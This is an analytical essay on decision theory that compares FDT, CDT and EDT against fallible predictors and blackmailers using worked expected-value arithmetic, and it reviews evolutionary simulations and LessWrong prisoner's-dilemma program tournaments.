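If Newcomb's predictor is right about each agent with the same probability p, one-boxers average more than two-boxers once p exceeds 50.05%. The threshold is low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that with a ratio of ten to one, p would have to exceed 55%. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take one. At 60%, one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000, so a timeless agent takes one box.

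In another simple model, the predictor reads the agent perfectly a share X of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill box B. A one-boxer finds the box full with probability X + ½(1 − X), and a two-boxer with probability ½(1 − X). The coin toss adds the same amount to both probabilities, so one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by X and has the higher expected payoff when X exceeds 0.1%. This is equivalent to the 50.05% accuracy threshold, since a predictor who reads agents 0.1% of the time and guesses otherwise is right 50.05% of the time. A biased coin would give the same threshold for X, because it would fill the box equally often for both kinds of agent.

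*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an experiment with learning agents, uses a predictor that works this way. With the paper's payoffs, two-boxing is the better choice only when the predictor's accuracy is below 55%, which means that it reads the agent less than 10% of the time.

### Error rates that depend on the agent

Leong objects that this model will usually be implausible because predictors won't predict all algorithms equally well. A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between agents. Suppose that 99% of people take both boxes and that a predictor expects everyone to do so. She is right 99% of the time, but box B is always empty, so nobody gains by leaving box A behind. Neal reports that Isaac Levi argued similarly in 1975 that high overall accuracy doesn't settle what to do in Newcomb's problem.

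To compare her options, an agent needs two probabilities specific to her own kind. Let q be the chance that box B is full if such an agent takes one box, and r the chance that it is full if she takes both. One-boxing has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of r × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value when q − r exceeds 0.001.

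Suppose the predictor reads a simple agent with 99% accuracy and a complex deliberator with only 60% accuracy. The average payoffs are:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent (q = 0.99, r = 0.01) | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Complex deliberator (q = 0.60, r = 0.40) | $600,000 | $401,000 |

The deliberator should take one box, which earns her $199,000 more than taking both. But she gets $390,000 less than a simple agent who makes the same choice. That $390,000 gap comes from how she thinks, and no choice she makes at the boxes will remove it. A deliberator who takes both boxes, however, gets $390,000 more than a simple two-boxer, because the predictor often mistakes her for a one-boxer.

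This problem is algorithm-dependent, so each kind of agent has its own row of payoffs. A timeless agent who knows her row picks the best entry in it. She therefore does at least as well as any agent for whom the predictor has the same error rates, but she can do worse than one for whom the error rates differ.

This isn't enough to support Leong's doubt, because the agent who beats the deliberator here is also a one-boxer. A CDT agent averages $11,000 if he is simple and $401,000 if he is complex, and the timeless deliberator does better than either. Suppose the predictor is right at least half the time about each kind of agent, whichever choice they make. Box B is then full at least half the time for a timeless one-boxer and at most half the time for a CDT agent, so he can average at most $1,000 more than she does, the amount in box A.

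That limit no longer holds if the predictor fills box B whenever she can't tell what someone will do. She is then wrong about every unreadable two-boxer, who leaves with $1,001,000. An unreadable timeless agent with accurate beliefs gets the same amount, because q and r are both 1 for that agent, who therefore takes both boxes too. A CDT agent earns much more than a timeless agent only if the predictor can't read the CDT agent at all but makes definite and often mistaken predictions about the timeless one. If box B is full for 60% of one-boxers like the timeless agent, that agent averages $600,000, which is $401,000 less than the CDT agent gets. Leong had this kind of loss in mind, though nothing about CDT makes its followers especially hard to read, since they take both boxes whatever they believe about the predictor.

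A predictor might instead leave the box empty when it is unsure what an agent will do. Unreadable agents then do best by taking both boxes, which gets them $1,000. That is as much as a perfectly readable CDT agent gets, but $999,000 less than a perfectly readable one-boxer gets.

### Finding out how well one is read

An agent in Newcomb's problem usually knows the predictor's general record, not her own q and r. Neal stipulates that nothing a participant knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. He notes that this condition is easier to believe when the record is very good. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a participant may suspect that she has some unusual trait, shared by fewer than one person in ten, that makes the record irrelevant to her. If the predictor is right 99.99% of the time, she will find it harder to believe that she belongs to the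 unlucky 0.01%.

A predictor can have a good overall record and still often be wrong about a small group. If she is wrong about 1% of all participants, and a group makes up a share s of them, she could be wrong about as many as 0.01/s of the group. For a group of 2%, that is half its members. A predictor with a 99% record might therefore do no better than guessing about people who have studied timeless decision theory, if they are a small enough part of the population. With a 99.99% record, she could be wrong about at most 0.5% of a group that makes up 2% of participants.

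Even a separate record for the group may not be enough. If everyone who follows FDT has taken one box so far, the record gives a good estimate of q but has no cases for estimating r. Someone has to work out r from how the predictor makes her forecasts.

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing can be worthwhile even if the agent is very unsure that the predictor can read people like her. If the predictor only guesses about such people, she is in the same position as if it were a fraud tossing a coin. One-boxing is therefore worthwhile if she sees even slightly more than a 0.1% chance that the predictor reads them with 99% accuracy.

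### Blackmail by a fallible predictor

In blackmail, a much lower rate of prediction error can make refusing the worse choice. In Yudkowsky and Soares's case, paying costs $1,000 and publication costs $1,000,000, so refusing is better only if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from fewer than 0.1% of those who would refuse.

The paper gives 0.09% as an error rate at which FDT recommends refusing, and then says that the agent pays at 0.011%. These figures conflict, because at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average, giving the agent even more reason to refuse. The second figure looks like a typo for 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average and paying is better.

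The threshold changes if the blackmailer also misses some people who would pay. Let a be the chance that an agent of a given kind receives the demand if she would pay, and b the chance if she would refuse. Paying costs a × $1,000 on average and refusing costs b × $1,000,000, so refusing is better only when a is more than a thousand times b. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, one-boxing is better even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

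An agent who relies on the average error rate can therefore lose money. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.05% of refusers overall, but all her mistakes are about the tenth of refusers who deliberate at great length. Her error rate for that tenth is 0.5%. A timeless agent in that tenth who goes by the average thinks refusing costs $500 on average, so she refuses, but it costs her $5,000 on average. She does $4,000 worse on average than a CDT agent, who pays the blackmailer $1,000, even though she knows the overall error rate exactly. If she also knew the rate for people like her, she would pay.

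How an agent fares against a blackmailer who can't read it at all depends on what the blackmailer does when in doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares's cautious blackmailer leaves such agents alone. A reckless blackmailer would send the demand to all of them, and those who refused would lose $1,000,000 every time. FDT recommends paying the reckless blackmailer, as CDT does, because refusing wouldn't prevent the demand.

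### What a forecast must share with the agent

So far, q and r have described what would follow from each choice, given the agent's way of thinking. They can differ from the success rates of past one-boxers and two-boxers even when those rates are accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of two pink calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, to distinguish dependence from mere correlation. If someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Likewise, if a forecast is merely correlated with an FDT agent's choice, she holds it fixed when she imagines choosing differently.

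According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a predictor and an agent may use entirely different decision functions, as long as the agent's function is an input to the predictor's. The driver in Parfit's story needn't resemble the traveller, but he has to respond to something that reflects how the traveller will decide.

MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people don't involve running the agent's algorithm or anything similar. The predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might know how the agent has behaved in the past, or she might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, so that he will struggle not to pick it up. In all these cases, FDT would apparently recommend taking two boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for the theory, because the intuition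 for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her forecasts.

Numbers help to show what is at stake. Suppose there are equally many Scots and English participants, that 90% of the Scots take one box, and that 90% of the English take two. The predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody else. She is right 90% of the time. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000, just as they would with a 90% accurate mind reader. Within each nationality, however, the choice makes no difference to the box:

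| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| English | $0 | $1,000 |

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that FDT is right to recommend two boxes here, because the agent's decision has no influence on the forecast. The table supports that reply. An EDT agent who knew her own nationality and how the predictor used it would also take both, since her choice would give her no further evidence about the box. Neal makes a similar point about a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that box B is empty, so she has no reason to leave the $1,000.

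*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* adds that a Scot who takes one box has mistaken the predictor for a cleverer one. Scots who realise this can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. This will work only until the predictor notices that Scots have started taking both boxes.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a predictor from a mere common cause by asking whether a CDT agent who could bind himself in advance would have reason to do so. The agent would resolve to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but he would have no reason to resolve to give up gum, since his genes would stay the same. A resolution also wouldn't change his nationality, so a predictor who goes by nationality is like a common cause. The test is less helpful when the predictor goes by a general impression of the agent, because a resolution might change that impression only slightly.

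### Partial dependence and sudden switches

MacAskill also argues that FDT makes the right choice depend on arbitrarily small details. Suppose some physical process both inclines people to take one box and puts money in box B. FDT recommends taking two boxes, because this is a mere regularity. Now suppose the process works through another agent, who looks at it and fills the box for likely one-boxers. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to switch to one box, because an agent is now making a prediction. If the process instead became gradually more sophisticated until it resembled a full predictor, he argues, a tiny physical change would at some point reverse FDT's advice.

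*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* denies that the second agent makes any difference. That agent looks only at the process, which doesn't depend on the decision, so FDT still recommends two boxes. But this answers only part of the objection, because a gradual series that ends with a full simulation of the decision-maker must pass from cases where the process doesn't depend on the decision to cases where it does.

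Commenting on MacAskill's post, Demski replied that sudden switches are normal in decision theory. An agent who values one option at 0.999 and another at 1 takes the second, and a very small change could reverse her choice. CDT's advice can also change with a slight adjustment to a coin that determines which of two causal structures holds.

In Demski's example of the two options, the agent loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly near the point where she switches. MacAskill's series could involve a much larger jump. If the forecast is 99% accurate throughout and dependence is all or nothing, FDT's estimate of the gain from one-boxing rises from −$1,000 to $979,000 in a single step. The jump disappears if dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it does when they say that an imperfect model weakens the connection between the agent and the forecast without removing it.

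Demski's treatment of the nationality case shows how a partial connection might work. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is part of why a particular Scot takes both boxes. If we imagine her taking one box instead, we may have to imagine the other readers of the tale doing so too. He adds that a change of 10% might be too small to affect the predictor.

Whether the shift is large enough depends on how the predictor uses the figures. If she fills the box for Scots whenever most of them take one box, a shift of ten percentage points matters only when Scots are split almost evenly. If she fills it with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box, the shift raises the chance of a full box by 0.10, a hundred times what the agent needs. Under that rule, one-boxing is the better choice if the agent's reasoning determines the choices of more than one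 Scot in a thousand. If none of the other five million Scots reasons as the agent does, her choice shifts the share by only 0.0000002, and she should take both boxes.

The same reasoning applies to the philosophy student if she has just joined the department and doesn't know what her fellow students choose. Neal grants that her own choice may then be good evidence of theirs, so EDT can recommend taking one box, but he thinks she should still take two. An FDT agent would need to know whether the other students reason as she does or merely make similar choices. Neal also imagines her as a former military intelligence officer who considers herself unlike the other students. She could then infer little about their choices from her own, or about herself from the predictor's record with philosophy students.

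No one has a general method for measuring partial dependence. MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note" for this reason. Demski accepts that this is a serious problem, though he thinks other theories will eventually face it too. He also shares the intuition that FDT, as it stands, takes both boxes too often.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to do without a general account. Its agent looks for a match between its own behaviour and that of something else, such as a predictor's model. It acts on the match only if it can verify it and gain by using it, and otherwise it follows CDT. The two behaviours may match under different labels. In one of MacAskill's examples, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. He argues that nothing settles whether the two run the same algorithm. On the pragmatic approach, it is enough that anyone can translate one calculator's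 answers into the other's.

The post works out what FDT advises against increasingly capable predictors. The agent takes both boxes against a predictor who judges by nationality, and usually against a shrewd human who relies on instinct. It takes one box against a full simulator. If the agent can tell whether it is inside the simulation, it takes one box there and both boxes in reality, and gets $1,001,000.

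The advice about the shrewd human seems hasty. If her instinct responds to the decision itself, it doesn't have to be very accurate to make one-boxing the better choice. Suppose she fills the box for 60% of one-boxers like the agent and 40% of two-boxers like the agent. If the agent's decision accounts for even a hundredth of that difference, q − r is 0.002, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. Taking both boxes is right only if her instinct responds almost entirely to traits the agent shares with people who choose differently, such as an accent or a profession.

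### Noise in what the agent observes

Predictors can make mistakes even when they know exactly how an agent thinks. Leong points out that a predictor who has an artificial agent's complete source code is still unlikely to know its exact observations, because of random noise. She can run the program, but she may have to give it a slightly different input from the one the real agent will receive.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT, the agent chooses what her decision function returns for the input she has actually received. If a model of her receives a slightly different input, it computes the same function for that input, so, read strictly, the formula doesn't connect the model's answer with hers. An agent who chooses a policy avoids this difficulty, since the policy also fixes what the model does with its input. This is another reason to prefer the version of FDT in which the agent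 chooses among policies.

When a predictor simulates an agent, noise causes errors only if the agent's choice depends on details the simulation gets wrong. If the agent takes one box whatever the room looks like, simulating the room with the wrong lighting doesn't affect the prediction. The predictor is more likely to err on an agent whose choice depends on a fine calculation.

An agent might refuse blackmail only when her evidence puts the blackmailer's error rate below 0.1%. Suppose her evidence puts it at 0.09%, so she will refuse. The blackmailer has a perfect copy of the agent's program, but the copy receives slightly different evidence. In one case in a hundred, the copy estimates the rate at just over 0.1% and pays. The blackmailer then sends a demand that the real agent refuses. The blackmailer's error rate for this agent is therefore at least 1%, and refusing costs the agent at least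 $10,000 on average, at least ten times what paying would cost.

The agent created most of that error by making her choice so sensitive to the evidence. If she refused regardless of small differences in her estimate, the copy would refuse too, and noise would no longer lead the blackmailer to expect payment. She could still plan to pay a blackmailer whose error rate was clearly high. A policy-choosing agent who understands the noise will adopt a coarser rule like this, but one who treats the 0.09% as fixed will lose more than a CDT agent.

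A difference between what the agent observes in the simulation and in reality can also help her if she recognises it. If the simulated room lacks some detail of the real one, she could take one box in the simulation and both in reality. MacAskill's Bomb case is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. The predictor therefore has to keep the model's input close to the real input and make sure the agent can't use any remaining difference to tell the two apart.

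A predictor who is unsure of the agent's exact situation could run several simulations and go by the majority. Neal considers a predictor who does this because each simulation is somewhat unreliable, and shows that the agent may then do best to choose at random. If the predictor runs very many simulations and the agent's chance device gives an independent result in each, the agent can use the trick that Nozick's footnote rules out. An agent who takes one box slightly more than half the time will almost always find box B full.

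## Which problems agents can expect to meet

These losses count more against a theory the more often agents meet the problems that cause them, and the more is at stake when they do. Wei Dai made this point in a discussion with Leong about whether Agent Simulates Predictor is a fair problem. He granted that defining a class of fair problems can help describe a particular theory's technical properties, but he suspected that the only other reason to define one was to excuse a theory from solving certain problems. To choose between theories, he proposed that people stop looking for a fair class and look instead for the theory with the best trade-offs on the problems that they and their AI systems will face.

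Leong credited the study of fair classes with producing CDT and TDT, saw it as separate from designing practical algorithms that cope with unfairness, and thought that both produce insights. The two proposals are compatible. Proofs such as the one that nobody beats Gloria require an exact class, but no proof about a class can show how many of an agent's problems belong to it, so anyone choosing a theory to follow also needs Dai's standard.

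Another participant in the discussion applied something like that standard to fairness. On this view, an infallible predictor is unfair because, as far as anyone knows, it can't exist. A demand that no general algorithm could always satisfy is fairer, because people do face such demands, for example from toddlers. By this standard, the textbook version of Newcomb's problem, which has an infallible predictor, looks less fair than some problems outside the target class.

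### A theory that recognises its problem

Dai's idea of an agent that identifies its problem and then switches to the appropriate theory would avoid the trade-off. For this to work, the agent has to tell the problems apart accurately and in time, and lose nothing by being more complicated.

How accurately an agent must tell genuine predictors from frauds depends on the stakes. Suppose half the predictors it meets are 99% accurate and the other half are frauds who toss a coin. On average, taking one box from a fraud costs the agent $1,000, and taking both from a genuine predictor costs it $979,000. Compared with an agent that always takes one box, an agent that classifies predictors correctly with probability c and acts on the result gains c × $1,000 per fraud and loses (1 − c) × $979,000 per genuine predictor. Classifying them pays only when c is above 979/980, or about 99.9%. An agent that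 is right 99% of the time earns $8,800 less, on average, for each pair of one fraud and one genuine predictor.

The agent can avoid this loss by treating its test as evidence instead of obeying it. If a 99% reliable test indicates a fraud, there is still a 1% chance that the predictor is genuine. One-boxing is worthwhile whenever that chance is above about 0.1%, so the agent one-boxes despite the result. An agent that weighs its uncertainty correctly never expects to do worse than it would by following one theory throughout, provided the test is free and nobody reacts to the agent running it.

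The agent also needs a standard for deciding which theory is appropriate. If it judges by causal effects once it is standing in front of the boxes, it will choose CDT and take both. To pick the theory that takes one box, it must already be judging theories timelessly. Dai's proposal is therefore not neutral between CDT and its rivals.

When a predictor cares only about the choice, an agent can still do well if it recognises the problem only after being examined. A predictor who examines the agent at seven o'clock can foresee that it will recognise Newcomb's problem at eight and take one box. But an agent facing someone who punishes agents for holding a particular theory has to switch theories before the inspection, and even that may not satisfy the punisher, as with the agents who rewrite themselves.

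Complexity is harder to avoid. An agent that switches between theories contains at least two of them and a test for choosing between them, so it takes longer to run than either theory alone. A predictor who can't follow the extra calculation may leave box B empty, as with the long test for fraud in Drescher's problem.

The combined theory is itself a decision theory, so if someone can write it in the formal language that Fallenstein uses, her method produces an evil problem for it too. Dai's argument gives a good reason to doubt that an agent that does well on one recognisable kind of problem must do worse on another, but it doesn't produce a theory that does best on every problem.

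### An evolutionary contest between FDT and CDT

Noah Topper tried to settle part of the dispute by simulation. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, he has FDT agents compete with CDT agents, leaving out EDT because of its problems and its unpopularity. After each generation, his program copies 1% of the agents, favouring high scorers, and removes 1%, mostly low scorers. It also changes 0.1% to a random type. A type that scores higher therefore tends to spread.

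In the first game, 10,000 agents play a one-off prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, 100 times per generation. Both players get 7 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. At the start, a third of the agents always cooperate, a third always defect and a third follow FDT. The defectors stand for CDT agents, who would defect here whatever they believed about their opponents.

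Before moving, each agent receives a signal that correctly identifies its opponent's type 90% of the time. An FDT agent cooperates if the signal indicates another FDT agent and defects otherwise. It cooperates with other FDT agents because the two will probably make the same move. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1.

Topper reports that FDT generally came to dominate the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents never found cooperation worthwhile, so they defected and spread no faster than the defectors. At about 65%, they eventually won. They also did well in six runs with randomly chosen payoffs. With mutation, they overcame a large initial majority of defectors, but without it, defectors continued to outnumber them by about nine to one.

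In the second game, 3,000 agents, half of each type, face Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor fills the larger box only if she expects the agent to leave the smaller prize when it sees both boxes full. The prizes are 10,000 and 1,000, and she is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent averages 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910, since it takes the smaller prize when she wrongly leaves the larger box empty. A CDT agent averages 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT spread so fast that it took over within 200 generations even when all the agents started as CDT agents.

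FDT did not always win when Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, though it quickly took over in three of six runs. His formulas imply that leaving the smaller prize is the better policy only when (2p − 1) × the larger prize exceeds p × the smaller one, where p is the predictor's accuracy. Otherwise FDT agents take both boxes too, so neither type has an advantage.

The third game asks each agent to guess two thirds of the average of everyone's guesses, from 0 to 100. Agents score more the closer they get. A third of them guess at random, so their guesses average 50. FDT agents assume that other FDT agents will guess as they do, while CDT agents base their forecast only on the random and FDT agents. In the first round, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

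This result depends heavily on how Topper models CDT. He concedes that his CDT agents are rather shallow, because nothing prevents a real CDT agent from forecasting what other CDT agents will do. If both types forecast everyone correctly, both guess g = ⅔ × (50 + g + g)/3, which gives g = 20, so neither does better. In a population of thousands, a CDT agent loses almost nothing by treating its own guess as independent of the average.

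None of the three games penalises FDT agents for how they think. The predictor in the second game is equally accurate about every agent, so the payoff depends only on choices and predictions of them. The signal in the prisoner's dilemma identifies an agent's type rather than its choice, but this helps FDT agents. If a fourth type cooperated in exactly the same circumstances as FDT agents but sent a different signal, FDT agents would usually defect against it, even though it would cooperate with them whenever they would cooperate with each other. The signal is also equally reliable for every type, so FDT agents are never at a disadvantage from being harder to identify.

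A player that rewards CDT agents would be easy to add. It could cooperate with anyone it reads as a defector and defect against everyone else. If it were right 90% of the time, a CDT agent would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 against it. An FDT agent that it misread as a defector 5% of the time would average at most 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.3. But players that reward a way of thinking for its own sake usually lower their own payoffs. This one would earn only 1 each time it cooperated with a defector, when defecting would have earned it 4, so its type would probably soon die out.

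### The tournament of 2013

Tournaments between computer programs provide a different kind of evidence, because many people write the programs and each person tries to anticipate what the others will submit. In 2013, the LessWrong user Alex Mennen organised a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code before choosing. Every program played every other once. A program that crashed or took more than ten seconds got the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector.

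*Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) attributes this outcome to the fragility of program analysis. But chance had a large effect on the ranking. Three identical programs, which always cooperated, scored 24, 26 and 28. One commenter then ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores:

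| Author | What the program did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Defected at random half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Defected every time in the official run | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated only with the three programs that always cooperated | 33 | 37.08 |

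The random programs fell from the top three places to third, sixth and seventh. Quinn's and selbram's programs, which almost always defected, came first and second. In this field, defection, which CDT recommends, did better than attempts to arrange cooperation by reading code. BloodyShrimp's program, which ran its opponents' code, came fourth with an average of 34.37.

Randomness gave some protection against programs that tried to predict their opponents' moves by running them. A program that runs Sy's once and copies the move it sees will cooperate while Sy's defects in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of matches, and defect while Sy's cooperates in another 16%. Several participants thought random programs would do much worse in a second tournament, because they are easy to recognise and a program that recognises one can safely defect.

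Running slowly could help or hurt a program. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any program that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and score nothing instead of the single point for mutual defection. At least one program, HonoreDB's, timed out against it. But several programs that simulated their opponents also ran a timer and defected if the simulation took too long. One LessWrong user planned an entry, never finished, that would treat any programming feature it couldn't analyse as a defection. BloodyShrimp objected that this would lead to too many mutual defections. Both the timers and the planned entry follow much the same rule as a driver who leaves travellers in the desert if he can't read them.

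The tournament also provides a rare comparison between programs that make the same choice in different ways. Selbram's program was complicated but defected against everyone. A commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* checked whether each program that had cooperated with selbram's would also have cooperated with a program that simply defects. All but two always would have, and one of those two moved at random, so only one clearly gave selbram's program an advantage because of how it was written.

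Even some of the programs that treated both defectors alike did so by accident. One cooperated with selbram's program because selbram's code contained the word "quine", a term for a program that prints its own source. It would have cooperated with the simple defector because that defector's code contained none of three suspicious words. The commenter didn't check whether any programs that defected against selbram's would have cooperated with the simpler one, so the comparison may miss cases in which complexity hurt selbram's program.

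### Running an opponent without reading it

In a second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, programs could not see their opponent's source code but could simulate the opponent before every move. Eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds with five seconds per move. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played again until there was a winner or a tie. The organiser repeated the tournament 1,000 times.

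Programs called CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot tied for first in 963 of the 1,000 runs. They simulated their opponents to see whether defection would bring punishment, and cooperated if it would. TatForTit won 32 runs, and CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied in the other five.

Four programs never survived the first stage. One always defected, and another sometimes defected at random. A third, Pip, had almost 500 dense lines of code for classifying opponents and switched between long stretches of cooperation and defection. The fourth simulated the last round to decide whether to cooperate. By contrast, a simple program that ran no simulations had the second-highest average score in the first stage but never reached the final.

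DavidMonRoBot's author made it easy to simulate by limiting its own simulations to a few hundred milliseconds, so that programs simulating it would be less likely to run out of time. The author also chose not to have it defect in the last round against opponents that used simulation, because they could have foreseen the defection.

One entrant described a strategy that penalizes opponents who plan to defect near the end. It defects if either player has defected before. In round 98, it also simulates the remaining rounds and defects from then on if it finds that the opponent would defect in either of the last two. Each player earns 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. An opponent who plans to defect only in the last round hopes to gain 2 points, but gets at most 3 from the last three rounds instead of the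 9 that mutual cooperation would have earned.

The 2014 result is therefore better evidence that being predictable can be an advantage, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because Pip and the random program differed from the winners in their choices as well as in their predictability. The elimination rules also rewarded beating others, not just earning points. TatForTit gave up 2 points in its match with CheeseBot to reduce CheeseBot's score by 7, which helped TatForTit reach the next stage. Much of the cooperation didn't require a timeless theory, since a CDT agent in a repeated game also has reason to avoid punishment.

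### Rewards for having the right code

A program can reward a particular algorithm even if it wasn't designed to penalise others. As *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* points out, the classic way to get cooperation between programs that read each other is to compare their text. A program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, since the opponent must then follow the same rule, and otherwise defects. It therefore defects even against a different program that would cooperate just as reliably, because it doesn't analyse what that program would do.

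LessWrong users tried a version of this in 2020, in a contest where successful programs became more numerous from round to round. A group called the Clone Army agreed to submit programs that checked each other's code and cooperated. Results survive from an unofficial version. According to *The Darwin Game*, the early leaders were EarlyBirdMimicBot and MeasureBot, which both exploited flaws in the game's software. A later instalment reports that EarlyBirdMimicBot took the lead at the Clone Army's expense and finished first.

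EarlyBirdMimicBot's author was afraid of malicious code, so the program was very selective about which opponents it simulated. It didn't simulate any program that looked at its opponent's source code, so a program had to give up that ability to be simulated. Leong worries about this kind of penalty for sophistication, which here came from ordinary caution. But the contest didn't compare programs that made the same choices and differed only in how easy they were to read.

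### The missing frequencies

Nobody has measured how often real agents gain or lose because of their algorithm rather than their choice. Topper chose his three games and the tournament organisers chose theirs, so the results don't show how common such games are outside the experiments. Which strategies did well also depended on the programs that entrants happened to submit.

Topper argues that humans live in conditions much like those of his simulation. Poker players study each other's faces, and he thinks norms of honour may have evolved because people can partly see who is trustworthy. If people are even modestly good at judging trustworthiness and treat trustworthy people modestly better, he says, people benefit from cooperating. This is a reasonable argument that predictors are common. But a nervous face can lead a lender to turn down an honest person as easily as it exposes a dishonest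 one, and Topper gives no estimate of how often either happens.

We can judge which algorithm-dependent problems are likely by looking at people's incentives. A driver makes money by correctly judging whether a traveller will pay, but someone who pays people merely for following CDT loses money. People who respond to an algorithm for its own sake should therefore be rare, unless they get some other satisfaction from it. People who use an algorithm as an easy way to predict someone's choices, or who turn away anyone they can't predict, have an ordinary motive and could be common. They may treat a timeless agent worse than a simpler one who would have made the same choice. Measuring how often this happens would require comparing how people treat agents who make the same choices but reason differently.
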